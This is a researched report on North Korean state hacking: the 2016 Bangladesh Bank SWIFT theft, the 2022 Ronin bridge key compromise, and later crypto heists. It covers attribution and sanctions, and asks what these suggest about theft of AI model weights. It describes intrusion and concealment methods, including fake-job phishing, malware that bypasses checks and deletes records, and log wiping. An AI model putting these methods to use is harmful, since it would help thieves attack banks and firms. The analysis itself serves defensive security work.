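# North Korea's cyber heists, the low cost of being identified, and what they suggest about theft of AI model weights

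## North Korea's state hackers and what it means to be identified

In North Korea's cyber heists, hackers working for the state steal money and cryptocurrency. They took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, about $620 million from the Ronin blockchain network in 2022 and about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025. On 29 October 2026 they took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's biggest exchange, in what is probably the largest crypto heist in history, according to The Straits Times' *Five things to know about North Korea’s TraderTraitor hackers* (2026). The victims discovered their losses within days and US authorities publicly blamed North Korea, but the thefts continued. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counts more than $13 billion in losses to suspected North Korean hacks from 2021 through 2026, according to Greig's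 *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026).

North Korea, or a state in a similar position, could also steal other valuable digital property. An obvious target is the weights of an advanced AI model, which are the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model. Anyone who copies them and has enough suitable computers can run the model without its developer's permission. Whether North Korea would try depends partly on what it has learned from a decade of heists about the consequences of getting caught. "Getting caught" can refer to several different events.

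### The agency and its hacking groups

Most of the hackers answer to the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), the country's main foreign intelligence agency. North Korea created it in 2009 by merging the army's Reconnaissance Bureau with two organs of the ruling party. The Korea Times' *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025) reports that North Korea first mentioned a "General Reconnaissance Information Bureau" in September 2025, and that South Korea's unification ministry took this to be an expanded RGB. Daily NK, an outlet that relies on anonymous sources inside the North, reported that the reorganisation joined satellite, cyber, signals and human intelligence in one system. Most writing about the heists still uses the old name. South Korean intelligence estimated in 2024 that the whole cyber force had around 8,400 people.

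The names of the hacking groups are harder to keep straight, because outsiders invented them. Security companies investigating intrusions name clusters of activity that share tools, servers and targets, and companies with different evidence group the activity differently. The name "Lazarus Group" is particularly loose. Public reporting often applies it to several North Korean units at once, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Lazarus Group* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of hackers and their methods.

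The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) maps the groups more exactly. The team consists of eleven governments that track breaches of UN sanctions. It places four groups under one RGB unit, the 110 Research Institute, and uses the name Lazarus Group only for those four. TraderTraitor and CryptoCore, which both steal cryptocurrency, grew out of a specialised team that the RGB formed in 2016 or 2017. Investigators at first tracked that team, a money-making arm of Lazarus, as a single group called APT38 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", meaning a skilled and patient intruder, usually a state). The monitoring team attributes the Bangladesh Bank theft to Temp.Hermit, a different group in the same institute that also attacked Sony Pictures, so the thieves of 2016 and those of 2026 may well be separate teams with the same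 employer.

The name "TraderTraitor" originally referred to malicious software. In April 2022, the FBI, the US Treasury and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, used it in CISA's *TraderTraitor* for a family of applications that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools. The hackers sent these to employees of cryptocurrency companies along with offers of well-paid jobs. The FBI now uses the name for the North Korean activity behind the Bybit and Binance thefts.

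### From sabotage to theft

In November 2014, hackers working for a North Korean government agency broke into Sony Pictures, published its confidential files and wiped its computers in retaliation for *The Interview*, a comedy that mocked the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. The attack brought in no money, but less than two years later, units of the same agency were stealing from banks.

Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya (2026) argue in *Beyond Lazarus* that North Korea's leadership valued hacking from the start because it was cheap, deniable and effective against richer and more networked enemies. They say it grew into a source of state revenue from roughly 2014. North Korea was already raising money through crime abroad, using smuggled cigarettes and counterfeit currency, and bank theft extended this practice. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team dates the turn to cryptocurrency to around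 2017, when the domestic economy was deteriorating, sanctions were tightening, and the fast-growing crypto industry had little regulation and poor security. *Assessed Cyber Structure and Alignments of North Korea in 2023* (Barnhart, Larsen and colleagues, 2023), a study by the security company Mandiant, adds a more practical reason. The crypto-focused groups appeared after the Bangladesh heist became notorious and the hackers had run into trouble stealing and laundering ordinary money.

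North Korea's bank thefts began before the tightest sanctions, so those sanctions cannot have started the stealing. They did raise the value of any income that needed no trading partner. North Korea's sabotage also continued after the thefts began. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and displays a demand for payment, infected more than 300,000 computers in over 150 countries.

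### How little legal trade was left

The UN Security Council passed ten resolutions against North Korea between 2006 and 2017 in response to its nuclear and missile programmes. The early ones aimed mainly at weapons and their financing. From 2016 the Council targeted the wider economy, and in 2017 it banned one export after another.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2006–2013 | UN resolutions 1718, 1874, 2087 and 2094 restrict the arms trade, freeze the assets of listed organisations and forbid financing that could help the weapons programmes |
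| January 2015 | The United States sanctions the RGB |
| March 2016 | UN resolution 2270 adds the RGB to the UN list; member states must freeze its assets and expel people who work for it |
| August 2017 | UN resolution 2371 bans exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood and caps the number of North Korean workers abroad |
| September 2017 | UN resolution 2375 bans textile exports, joint ventures and new work permits |
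| December 2017 | UN resolution 2397 tightens the limit on refined oil imports and orders all workers home by December 2019 |
| September 2019 | The United States sanctions Lazarus Group and two subgroups, Bluenoroff and Andariel |

Coal, textiles and seafood had been among North Korea's main legal exports. By 2019, sanctions kept the government out of most normal commerce with Western and other countries, according to FCW's *North Korean hacking groups hit with Treasury sanctions* (2019). That September, the United States sanctioned Lazarus Group, which was part of an agency that the US had already sanctioned in January 2015 and the UN had listed in March 2016, according to Willkie's *OFAC targets North Korean state-sponsored cyber attackers* (2019).

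American sanctions can also affect business outside the United States. In its March 2020 notice *Treasury Sanctions Individuals Laundering Cryptocurrency for Lazarus Group*, the U.S. Department of the Treasury warned foreign banks that they could face restrictions on their US accounts if they knowingly handled significant transactions for the two Chinese launderers it had sanctioned.

None of this cut North Korea off completely. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found 1,000 to 1,500 North Korean IT workers in China, in breach of the rules on labour, and a plan to send 40,000 labourers to Russia. The UN's panel of experts on the sanctions disbanded in April 2024, according to MLex's *North Korean cyber operations, IT worker activity laid out in monitoring report* (2025). The monitoring team believes this left the world without an effective international mechanism to report breaches.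 Any new penalty for a hack therefore falls on a country that has lost most of its legal trade but could still lose its illicit dealings with China and Russia.

### Ledgers, wallets and keys

A blockchain is a public ledger of transfers that many computers copy and check under shared rules. No bank can cancel an entry once the network has accepted it. The ledger assigns each balance to an address, a string of characters that need not be linked to anyone's name. A wallet is the software or device that manages a user's addresses and the private keys that control them. A private key is a very large secret number that the owner uses to sign transfers. The network accepts any correctly signed transfer, whoever signed it, so a thief who learns the key can spend the money.

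In April 2018 an employee of a cryptocurrency exchange, where customers trade and store such assets, unwittingly downloaded North Korean malware from an email. The intruders obtained private keys from the exchange's servers and stole cryptocurrency worth $250 million, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. The keys let them transfer the funds without forging a signature or getting a banker's help. A drawback for thieves is that anyone can look up where the stolen cryptocurrency goes next.

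Model weights have no such ledger. They are files, and a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, so the owner sees nothing missing.

### Four kinds of exposure

Accounts of the heists often run together four events that have very different consequences for the thief.

If the victim or one of its partners notices the hackers before the theft, the victim can cut off their access and may lose nothing. The hackers run this risk only during the dwell time, which here means the time between first access and the theft. That time can be short, and CISA and its partners found that TraderTraitor hackers sometimes finished their work within a week of breaking in.

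Detection after the theft means that somebody notices the loss, perhaps without knowing who caused it. If the response is fast, thieves can lose a great deal of money before anyone identifies them. The US Secret Service said that within minutes of the Binance theft it was working with companies to find and freeze a significant portion of the assets, and Greig reported that experts estimated about $3 billion was frozen in the first days.

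In private attribution, investigators identify who was responsible but keep the finding to themselves or share it with a chosen few. In 2024, some of the governments in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team gave China most of their information about North Korean hacking income and its handlers on Chinese territory, including the identities of individuals, and they published it in October 2025. Private attribution lets one government press another quietly, but it puts no public pressure on anyone.

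Governments and companies now publicly name the culprit within days of a large theft. Hackers robbed Bybit on 21 February 2025. Investigators quickly suspected Lazarus Group, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge*, and on 26 February the FBI named North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). After the Binance theft, the tracing company TRM Labs named TraderTraitor while Binance had not confirmed a culprit, as Kanchwala reported in *Who is TraderTraitor, The North Korean Hacking Unit* (2026). The FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October, two days after the theft, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026).

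The hackers appear to hide carefully until the assets move and to tolerate being named afterwards, though this pattern still needs testing against the individual cases. There is plenty of evidence that they hide. Lazarus Group hackers have routinely deleted log files, altered the dates on their own files and used scripts that erase their malware, according to MITRE ATT&CK. Binance's chief executive said that the intruders there destroyed their tools and traces as they went.

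North Korea's tolerance of being identified is less certain, since a hacker who wipes a server also makes his employer harder to identify. DomainTools' *DPRK Malware Modularity* (2026) describes the country's lines of malware as deliberately kept separate, in part to resist attribution. Clifford and colleagues think that the constant reshuffling of units serves mainly to keep the agencies competing for Kim's favour, but they add that it complicates foreign attempts at attribution and sanctions. A state may therefore prefer to stay anonymous but still consider an operation worth the exposure.

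### How investigators name a culprit

Attribution starts with what hackers reuse. Good malware takes work to write, so hackers carry pieces of it from one attack to the next. In the April 2018 exchange theft, the U.S. Department of the Treasury recognised code from Celas Trade Pro, a fake trading application that Lazarus Group had earlier offered through its own website.

Hackers also need email accounts, rented servers and internet connections. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team ties one RGB office to particular ranges of internet addresses, and the security company Kudelski Security found that North Korea's undercover IT workers and its hacking teams used the same exit points from private internet relays. Such links connect intrusions to one another, so a single slip that leads back to Pyongyang can identify who was behind all of them. The security company DeepStrike recounts that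 in 2018 US prosecutors charged one North Korean programmer with taking part in a conspiracy that included the Sony Pictures, Bangladesh Bank and WannaCry attacks.

Cryptocurrency thefts also leave evidence on a public ledger. If money from a new theft arrives at an address that investigators have already tied to an old one, the same people probably control both flows. After the Bybit theft, the FBI published about fifty Ethereum addresses that it said were run by TraderTraitor hackers or closely connected to them. This evidence weakens as the money moves. Michael Barnhart, first author of the Mandiant study and now at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers almost immediately, so observers who think they are watching North Koreans move the money are actually watching the launderers.

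A single clue is not enough to identify a hacker, because criminals copy one another's code and a rival could plant false evidence. Investigators need several independent pieces of evidence that point to the same culprit. Governments may also hold secret intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. The FBI's notice on Bybit lists addresses but does not explain how the bureau reached its conclusion. Careful investigators state how sure they are. Britain's cybersecurity agency, for example, judged it "highly likely" that Lazarus Group was behind WannaCry.

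Analysts can also be surer which country a group works for than which agency. Mandiant had high confidence that APT45, another name for the Andariel group, works for the North Korean state, but only moderate confidence that it belongs to the RGB. Barnhart and colleagues suspect that hackers from different groups work in the same place or even share computers, which would make the groups harder to tell apart. Uncertainty about the agency or group hardly matters to a government deciding whether to punish North Korea, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know whether one team learned from another's exposure.

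Pyongyang denies responsibility for the hacks. Most recently, Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, dismissed the FBI's announcement about Binance as "a trite provocation", according to BNN Bloomberg's *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe* (2026). Such denials probably persuade few specialists, but they give a friendly government a reason, if it wants one, to treat the matter as unproved.

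## Forged payment orders at Bangladesh Bank, 2016

In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, ordered payments of about $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed). They got away with $81 million. The theft is better documented than the big cryptocurrency heists that came later, because it led to a criminal investigation, a long lawsuit and a public analysis of the malware.

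*Criminal Complaint* gives the fullest public account of the break-in. It is a sworn statement by an FBI agent, Shields, which US prosecutors filed in June 2018 to charge Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. *Two bytes to 951m* (2016), a report by the British defence and security company BAE Systems, explains the software that hid the theft. Accounts of what bank staff in Dhaka, New York and Manila did during those days come mostly from reporters, who obtained police reports and internal documents and interviewed officials.

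### A year inside the network

The hackers were looking up banks in Bangladesh by 7 October 2014, before the attack on Sony Pictures became public. On 29 January 2015 they sent ten emails to sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank. The supposed sender, "Rasel Ahlam", asked for a job and included a link to his résumé. These were phishing emails, meant to trick the reader into opening a malicious file. The hackers sent two more on 23 February. By the next day at least three of the bank's computers had tried to download the file.

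In March 2015 the hackers saved a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return, on the network. Shields explains that it imitated TLS, the encryption that ordinary websites use, so that security software would probably ignore its traffic. In May 2015, nine months before the theft, somebody opened bank accounts in Manila under false names.

Bangladesh Bank was poorly protected. A police forensics chief told Reuters reporters Das and Spicer that the bank had no firewall and used second-hand $10 switches to connect the computers linked to SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks send each other payment orders. Even so, the hackers did not reach the SWIFT system until January 2016. On 20 January they installed a second backdoor, which ran in a computer's memory and left little on its hard drive. On 29 January, after at least four login attempts, they got into the server that handled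 the bank's SWIFT messages. They also had a SWIFT operator's username and password, and made several brief test logins before the theft.

The dwell time was therefore about a year, compared with less than a week in some of TraderTraitor's later thefts.

### Thirty-five payments

Bangladesh's weekend falls on Friday and Saturday. At about 8:55 p.m. on Thursday 4 February, after most staff had gone home, the hackers began sending payment orders to New York, where it was 9:55 a.m.

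Because the orders came from Bangladesh Bank's own terminal with a real operator's credentials, the network treated them as genuine, and the thieves did not have to break into the New York Fed or SWIFT itself. The New York Fed said afterwards that the orders were "fully authenticated", according to Reuters' *Here's How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016).

The first attempt failed on a formality. None of the 35 orders named a correspondent bank, the intermediary that passes money on to the recipient's bank, so the New York Fed rejected them all. The hackers corrected the format and sent all 35 again. This time five went through automatically. (Masley (2023), in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, a New York court decision, quotes the bank's own lawyers as counting 36 orders.)

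The forged orders should have looked strange, because they were for 35 payments in one day, mostly to individuals. In the eight months to January 2016, Bangladesh Bank had sent the New York Fed 285 payment instructions, fewer than two per working day, and none was for a payment to an individual. But Das and Spicer found that the New York Fed had no system for spotting fraud in real time. It usually looked for unusual payments the day after it received the orders.

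Four of the five successful orders went to accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corp (RCBC), one of the largest banks in the Philippines.

| Orders | Amount | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| 30 orders | About $850 million | The New York Fed never paid it |
| 1 order to Sri Lanka | $20 million | The New York Fed paid it and got it back |
| 4 orders to RCBC in Manila | $81 million ($6 million, $30 million, $20 million and $25 million) | The New York Fed paid it; Bangladesh has recovered about $15 million |
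| All 35 orders | About $951 million | |

### How the malware hid the orders

The bank's SWIFT server ran a program called Alliance Access, which kept a copy of each message in a database and printed confirmations on paper. Either record could have revealed the theft, so the hackers tampered with both.

The attackers first had to bypass a check inside the software. BAE Systems found that one component tested some condition, perhaps whether a user had permission, and jumped to a "failed" routine if it was not met. The malware replaced that two-byte jump instruction with two instructions that do nothing. The program then continued as if every test had succeeded, and the malware could change the database.

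The malware used an encrypted file to identify the hackers' transactions. When it found a matching message, it used the reference number and sender to find the record in the database and delete it. It also altered the amounts in messages about the account's balance, presumably so that nobody would notice the missing money. Another part of the malware reported to a remote server every hour whether anyone had logged in to the SWIFT system.

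The malware was designed to falsify the paper records by intercepting confirmations on their way to the printer and sending doctored copies instead. The hackers had written the print files for a specific model, the HP LaserJet 400 M401. But the printer produced nothing. Das and Spicer report that malware disabled it, though the hackers may have broken it by accident while trying to change what it printed.

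The malware was set to run in a loop until 6 a.m. on Saturday 6 February, when the main program was supposed to have a second program erase it. The second program would overwrite the file with random data before deleting it, so that investigators could not recover it. But bank staff had shut the server down on Friday. According to Shields, when they restarted it on Saturday, the main program never sent the instruction to delete, so the malware survived.

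This means the hackers designed the concealment to last only about 33 hours from the first order. The end point makes sense because it was 7 p.m. on Friday in New York. The New York Fed's working week was over, so even if someone in Dhaka noticed the theft at once, they would have trouble reaching anyone who could help before Monday.

### Delays in Dhaka, New York and Manila

That is roughly what happened. The malware delayed discovery by a day and a half, and three sets of days off gave the thieves the rest of their time.

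| Day | Dhaka | New York | Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February | Hackers send the orders in the evening | The Fed pays five orders and, at the end of the day, queries 12 others | Night; banks closed |
| Friday 5 February | Weekend; staff on duty find no printouts and go home | The Fed reviews all the orders by hand and sends two more queries | Somebody withdraws $22.7 million |
| Saturday 6 February | Staff print the messages at about 12:30 p.m. and discover the theft | Weekend | Weekend |
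| Sunday 7 February | The bank's governor learns of the theft | Weekend | Weekend |
| Monday 8 February | The bank gets SWIFT working and asks New York and RCBC to stop the payments | The Fed warns the intermediary banks | Lunar New Year holiday |
| Tuesday 9 February | The bank hears that the Fed has acted | | Nearly $58 million leaves the accounts before RCBC freezes them |

Jubair Bin-Huda, the official on duty in Dhaka on Friday, thought the printer was faulty, as it had been before. He asked colleagues to fix it and left at about 11:15 a.m. The New York Fed's queries were not reaching Dhaka, partly because of the malware, and the Fed did not try any other way of making contact.

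When the staff discovered the theft on Saturday, they had no emergency contact in New York. They sent three messages to an email address they found on the New York Fed's website. The first said their system had been hacked and asked for all payments to stop. Huda also tried telephone and fax numbers from the website. Nobody answered because the New York Fed staffed these channels only on weekdays. It later set up a 24-hour hotline for about 250 account holders, according to one of Das and Spicer's sources.

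Bangladesh Bank detected the theft less than two days after it began, but most of the stolen money left the Manila accounts three days after the detection. The hackers needed a slow response more than they needed secrecy. The bank did not disclose the theft until 7 March.

### Why the other $850 million stayed in New York

In the popular version of the story, a spelling mistake saved the money. DW's *Typo foils billion-dollar bank heist* reports that Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, became suspicious because a hacker wrote "fandation" instead of "foundation".

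The spelling mistake was only in the $20 million order to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, and it saved that money. According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, which gives the spelling as "fundation", the New York Fed had already paid the order. Deutsche Bank and a Sri Lankan bank asked Bangladesh Bank about it, and the money was returned. Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery* reports that an internal Bangladesh Bank document credits the Sri Lankan bank, Pan Asian Banking Corp, with spotting the error.

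The New York Fed did not pay the other 30 orders. After paying the first five, its staff set several others aside to check whether they complied with US sanctions. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, later wrote to Carolyn Maloney, a member of Congress, that staff had found these payments "potentially suspicious" during the check. According to Das and Spicer's sources, the word "Jupiter" caused the most alarm. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street in Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company that were under US sanctions against Iran but had no known connection to the theft.

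The four Manila orders that the New York Fed paid also contained the word "Jupiter", so a match with the sanctions list cannot by itself explain why those four went through and the others did not. Maloney planned to ask the New York Fed about this. The detail about the name comes from anonymous sources, and Baxter confirmed in his letter only that staff were checking for sanctions problems. It seems clear that the New York Fed held the 30 orders before anyone in Dhaka knew about the theft, and that the misspelling had nothing to do with the hold.

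### From RCBC to the casinos

RCBC and Bangladesh Bank give different accounts of what happened in Manila. RCBC officials told a Philippine Senate committee that Bangladesh Bank's requests to freeze the money were in the wrong format and not marked urgent, so they sat among many other unread messages until staff reached them on Tuesday evening. By then, only $68,305 remained in the four accounts.

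Bangladesh Bank alleges that people at RCBC took part in the scheme. In the passages that Masley quotes, it claims that RCBC put a hold on the accounts early on Friday evening and that senior managers lifted it about 45 minutes later. It also claims that somebody signed RCBC out of SWIFT on Sunday morning and nobody signed back in until 9:11 a.m. on Tuesday. Staff then allegedly forwarded the stop requests to the branch and emptied the accounts within an hour. The branch's security cameras were not working from 4 to 9 February, and Bangladesh Bank alleges that an employee handed over cash in a cardboard box. Masley was deciding whether the lawsuit could proceed and did not rule on the truth of these claims.

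RCBC sacked the branch manager in March 2016. She said she was unfairly taking the blame for following her superiors' orders.

Philippine law also helped the thieves. Nobody could freeze stolen funds until a criminal case had begun, and casinos were exempt from the laws against money laundering, according to The Daily Star. The money passed through more bank accounts, a money-transfer business and casino junkets, which bring in gamblers and handle their money. Three casinos received it in pesos, and most of it disappeared there.

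Shields attributes another theft that year to the same hackers, who moved about $100 million from a bank in Africa to accounts in several Asian countries. The receiving banks returned the money when the African bank asked. In Manila, by contrast, either incompetence or collusion kept the money moving. Theft through the banking system therefore depends on what the receiving banks do.

### Lawsuits and recoveries

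According to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026), Bangladesh has recovered about $15 million, which the Philippine government got from the owner of one casino, and about $66.4 million is still missing. Those rounded figures add up to slightly more than $81 million. The Daily Star puts the recovered amount at $18 million, which may include money that investigators found but had not handed over.

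Bangladesh Bank sued in a US federal court in Manhattan in 2019, and its current suit against RCBC and others is in a New York state court. RCBC argued that the case did not belong there. The judge, Masley, ruled in January 2023 that it did, because the money had left an account in New York through RCBC's correspondent accounts. An appeals court dismissed three of the claims in February 2024 but let the rest continue, according to *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024). The case was still far from finished in April 2026, when Masley (2026) ruled in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* on the 57th motion, which was about keeping documents secret.

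In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of the full $81 million from RCBC, as BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025) reported. Police had used evidence from the Philippine government to request the order, according to the news agency UNB. More than a year later the missing money had not come back.

The criminal case in Bangladesh has moved even more slowly. Huda filed it in March 2016 without naming a suspect. In June 2026, the Bangladeshi news site Arthosuchak reported that a draft police charge sheet implicates nine Bangladesh Bank officials, including Atiur Rahman, who was governor at the time of the theft (Khan 2026). On 25 November 2026, the police missed the deadline for their investigation report for the hundredth time, and the court gave them until 30 December.

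SWIFT executives raised suspicions of an insider in emails to Rahman in February 2016, and a government panel said in May that it suspected some inside help. The hackers could have used the phishing emails to get in without an insider, but this does not rule one out.

### The evidence against North Korea

When BAE Systems published its analysis in April 2016, it did not know who was responsible. The FBI's later case depended on records that a private company could not obtain. Investigators used about 100 search warrants to examine roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to foreign countries.

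Much of that evidence concerns the accounts behind the phishing emails. The hackers used one of them to write to Bangladesh Bank and to research an actor in *The Interview*, the film that prompted the attack on Sony Pictures. Another had 37 Bangladesh Bank addresses in its contacts. A device that logged in to that account also logged in to one under the alias "Kim Hyon Woo", which the hackers used in several attacks. Mobile devices tied to the account that first researched Bangladeshi banks had connected from a North Korean internet address.

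The hackers also made a mistake at the bank itself. In one attempt to log in to the SWIFT server, they used the name of a South American currency exchange, which was not a user at Bangladesh Bank. The same hackers had been targeting that exchange, and Shields thinks somebody running several intrusions at once mixed them up. One device managed both the web domains that investigators found on a Bangladesh Bank computer and others that a computer at the exchange had tried to contact, which supports this explanation.

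The malware provides separate evidence. The hackers typed a 24-character password to install their second backdoor at Bangladesh Bank. A foreign agency investigating another North Korean intrusion found a password that ended in the same 21 characters, and neither password had appeared in public. The hackers at the African bank used the Bangladesh password unchanged. Malware from banks in Vietnam and the Philippines contained an almost identical copy of the routine that erased files at Bangladesh Bank. Another program containing that routine shared its underlying code with a worm from Sony's network.

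Shields concedes that any one of these similarities could mean that programmers had shared or sold their code, but he argues that there are too many for that to explain them all. The overlap in accounts and devices strengthens his argument, since someone who buys malware does not get the seller's email accounts with it. Outsiders can examine the malware, because someone in Bangladesh uploaded it to public collections, but they mostly have to trust the FBI about the account records.

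The evidence against the group is also stronger than the evidence about what Park did personally. He worked for Chosun Expo, a North Korean government front company, and Shields connects email accounts in his name to accounts the hackers used. But Park may have shared those accounts, and the links don't show that he sent the payment orders himself.

Prosecutors filed the complaint under seal on 8 June 2018, accusing Park of conspiring to commit computer crimes and wire fraud. The Justice Department made it public on 6 September (Kahn 2018, *Justice Department Charges North Korean Spy for Sony, Bangladesh Bank, and WannaCry*). Formal public attribution came 31 months after the theft, compared with five days for Bybit.

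In February 2021 U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors added two more North Koreans, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il, to the case, according to The Daily Star. The expanded indictment lists Bangladesh Bank alongside banks in Mexico, Malta and Pakistan. No court has tested the evidence against Park at trial. He had returned home from China four years before he was charged, according to the BBC's *The Lazarus heist*, and so was beyond the reach of American police.

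## Stolen signing keys at the Ronin bridge, 2022

On 23 March 2022, hackers used five digital signatures to move 173,600 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and 25.5 million USDC (a token tied to the US dollar) from the Ronin bridge to their own address. Unlike the Bangladesh Bank thieves, who needed banks in Manila to accept the stolen money and pay it out, they did not need a bank. Sky Mavis, the company that ran the bridge, did not notice the theft for six days.

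### What the bridge held

Ronin is the blockchain behind Axie Infinity, an online game in which players collect digital pets and earn tokens they can sell. The Vietnamese company Sky Mavis created both. In November 2021 the game had 2.7 million daily players, according to The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world's most popular crypto*, and some people in Southeast Asia made a living from it. Players who wanted cash first had to exchange their winnings for ether or USDC, which they could do through the bridge (Fortune, 2022).

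A bridge is software that holds assets on one blockchain and issues matching assets on another. *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges* (Samiha, Rahman and Mukta, 2026) describes a common design. A user locks ether in a contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, and the bridge creates the same amount of "wrapped" ether on the other chain. When the user destroys the wrapped ether, the bridge releases the original. Each wrapped ether on Ronin was therefore a claim on a real one in the bridge's contract on Ethereum. The pool of money in that contract grew as the game grew.

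A contract on one blockchain cannot read the records of another, so the contract on Ethereum relied on nine validators to confirm that a user had really given up wrapped ether on Ronin. Each validator was a computer that signed genuine deposits and withdrawals with its own private key. The contract paid out once five of the nine had signed, and it could not detect a false withdrawal that carried five valid signatures.

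Sky Mavis said in its first disclosure of the theft, Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), that it chose a threshold of five because some validators had fallen behind the rest of the network or got stuck while catching up. With that threshold, withdrawals could continue with four validators not working, whereas a threshold of eight would have stopped withdrawals whenever two validators weren't working. The developers later admitted that they had "made some trade-offs", according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*.

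### Four keys and a leftover permission

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so hackers who got deep enough into its network could collect four signatures, one short of the threshold.

They got the fifth from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that supported the game and ran its own validator. (A DAO, or "decentralised autonomous organisation", is a group whose members usually make decisions by online vote.) In November 2021 Ronin was overloaded with users, and Sky Mavis asked the DAO to help it distribute free transactions. The DAO put the company on an allowlist that let it sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody took Sky Mavis off the list. Three months later, the hackers used a Sky Mavis server that handled fee-free transactions to get the DAO validator's signature.

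Sky Mavis is inconsistent about whether the hackers had the DAO's key. In both the disclosure and its later post-mortem, Ronin's *Back to Building*, it counts five compromised private keys, but it also says the hackers got the DAO's signature through the server, which would not have required the key. The contract checked only signatures, so the theft would have worked either way.

In *Lessons Not Learned*, a study of 72 bridge hacks, Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026) stress that Ronin's contract worked exactly as written. An audit of the code would have found no bug, because the weakness was in who held the keys.

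### What nine validators are worth

Suppose hackers have a 10% chance of breaking into any given organisation, and each break-in is independent of the others. The 10% is invented, but it allows a comparison.

If nine separate organisations hold the keys, the hackers must break into at least five. The chance that they get exactly five is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, where 126 is the number of ways to choose five validators from nine. Adding the much smaller chances of getting six or more gives a total of about 0.09%.

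If Sky Mavis holds four keys, the hackers need to break into only Sky Mavis and one of the other five validators. The chance of that is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 4.1%. If Sky Mavis can also use the DAO's signature, the hackers need to break into only Sky Mavis, and the chance is 10%.

| Arrangement | Break-ins needed | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Nine independent validators, five signatures required | 5 | 0.09% |
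| Sky Mavis holds four, five signatures required | 2 | 4.1% |
| Sky Mavis holds four and can use a fifth, five signatures required | 1 | 10% |
| Sky Mavis holds four, eight signatures required | 5 | 0.005% |

In this example, giving four keys to one company multiplied the risk by 46. The forgotten permission then multiplied it by only about two and a half, though it gets most of the attention in accounts of the theft. *SoK* (2024), a survey of bridge designs, classes Ronin as a bridge operated by a single entity.

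Real break-ins are not independent, because the same hackers try the same tricks on everyone and validators often run the same software. Even nine separate organisations would therefore have been less safe than the first row suggests. A network with a hundred validators would be no safer if one company could still sign for enough of them, so Sky Mavis was only partly right to blame the theft on having too few.

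### The fake job offer

The hackers therefore had to break into only one company. Sky Mavis has confirmed little about how they did it. In its post-mortem, the company wrote that its employees faced constant spear-phishing (deceptive messages tailored to a particular person) and that the hackers had compromised one employee, who had since left.

The Block reported in July 2022 that people claiming to represent a company that did not exist had encouraged Sky Mavis staff to apply for jobs. A senior engineer applied, went through several rounds of interviews and received an offer with very generous pay. The offer came as a PDF, and when he downloaded it, spyware got into Ronin's systems.

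Two anonymous people with direct knowledge of the matter told The Block that the engineer had applied to a fake company. Only one of them said the approaches came through LinkedIn, and The Block also attributes the rounds of interviews to a single source. Sky Mavis declined to comment. The same day, the security company ESET reported that Lazarus Group hackers had posed as recruiters to reach aerospace and defence contractors, but it did not connect this to Sky Mavis.

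A year later, McMillan and Volz (2023) told much the same story in a Wall Street Journal article, *How North Korea's Hacker Army Stole $3 Billion in Crypto*, but described the malicious document as something for the engineer to review during the interview process, not the job offer itself. They gave no source for this part of the story, so it may not be independent confirmation. They quoted Sky Mavis's chief operating officer, Aleksander Larsen, on the damage to the company but not on how the hackers got in.

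The Block's story is probably right in outline. It fits Sky Mavis's admission about the employee and an April 2022 warning from US agencies that North Korean hackers were sending job offers to staff at cryptocurrency companies. If The Block is also right that the approaches began in 2022, the hackers went from first contact to theft in less than twelve weeks, compared with about a year at Bangladesh Bank.

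### Six days without an alarm

The hackers emptied the bridge in two transactions on 23 March. Anyone could see both on Ethereum's public ledger, but Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. In its accounts of the theft, the company mentions nothing like the doctored records at Bangladesh Bank.

Players had little reason to notice either. The hackers took the ether on Ethereum and left the wrapped ether on Ronin alone, so players' balances looked the same as before, although there was no longer enough money behind them. On 29 March a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and could not. The user's report led Sky Mavis to discover the theft, and it told the public that same day. (Some accounts, including Ronin's own announcement when the bridge reopened, wrongly give 29 March as the date of the theft.)

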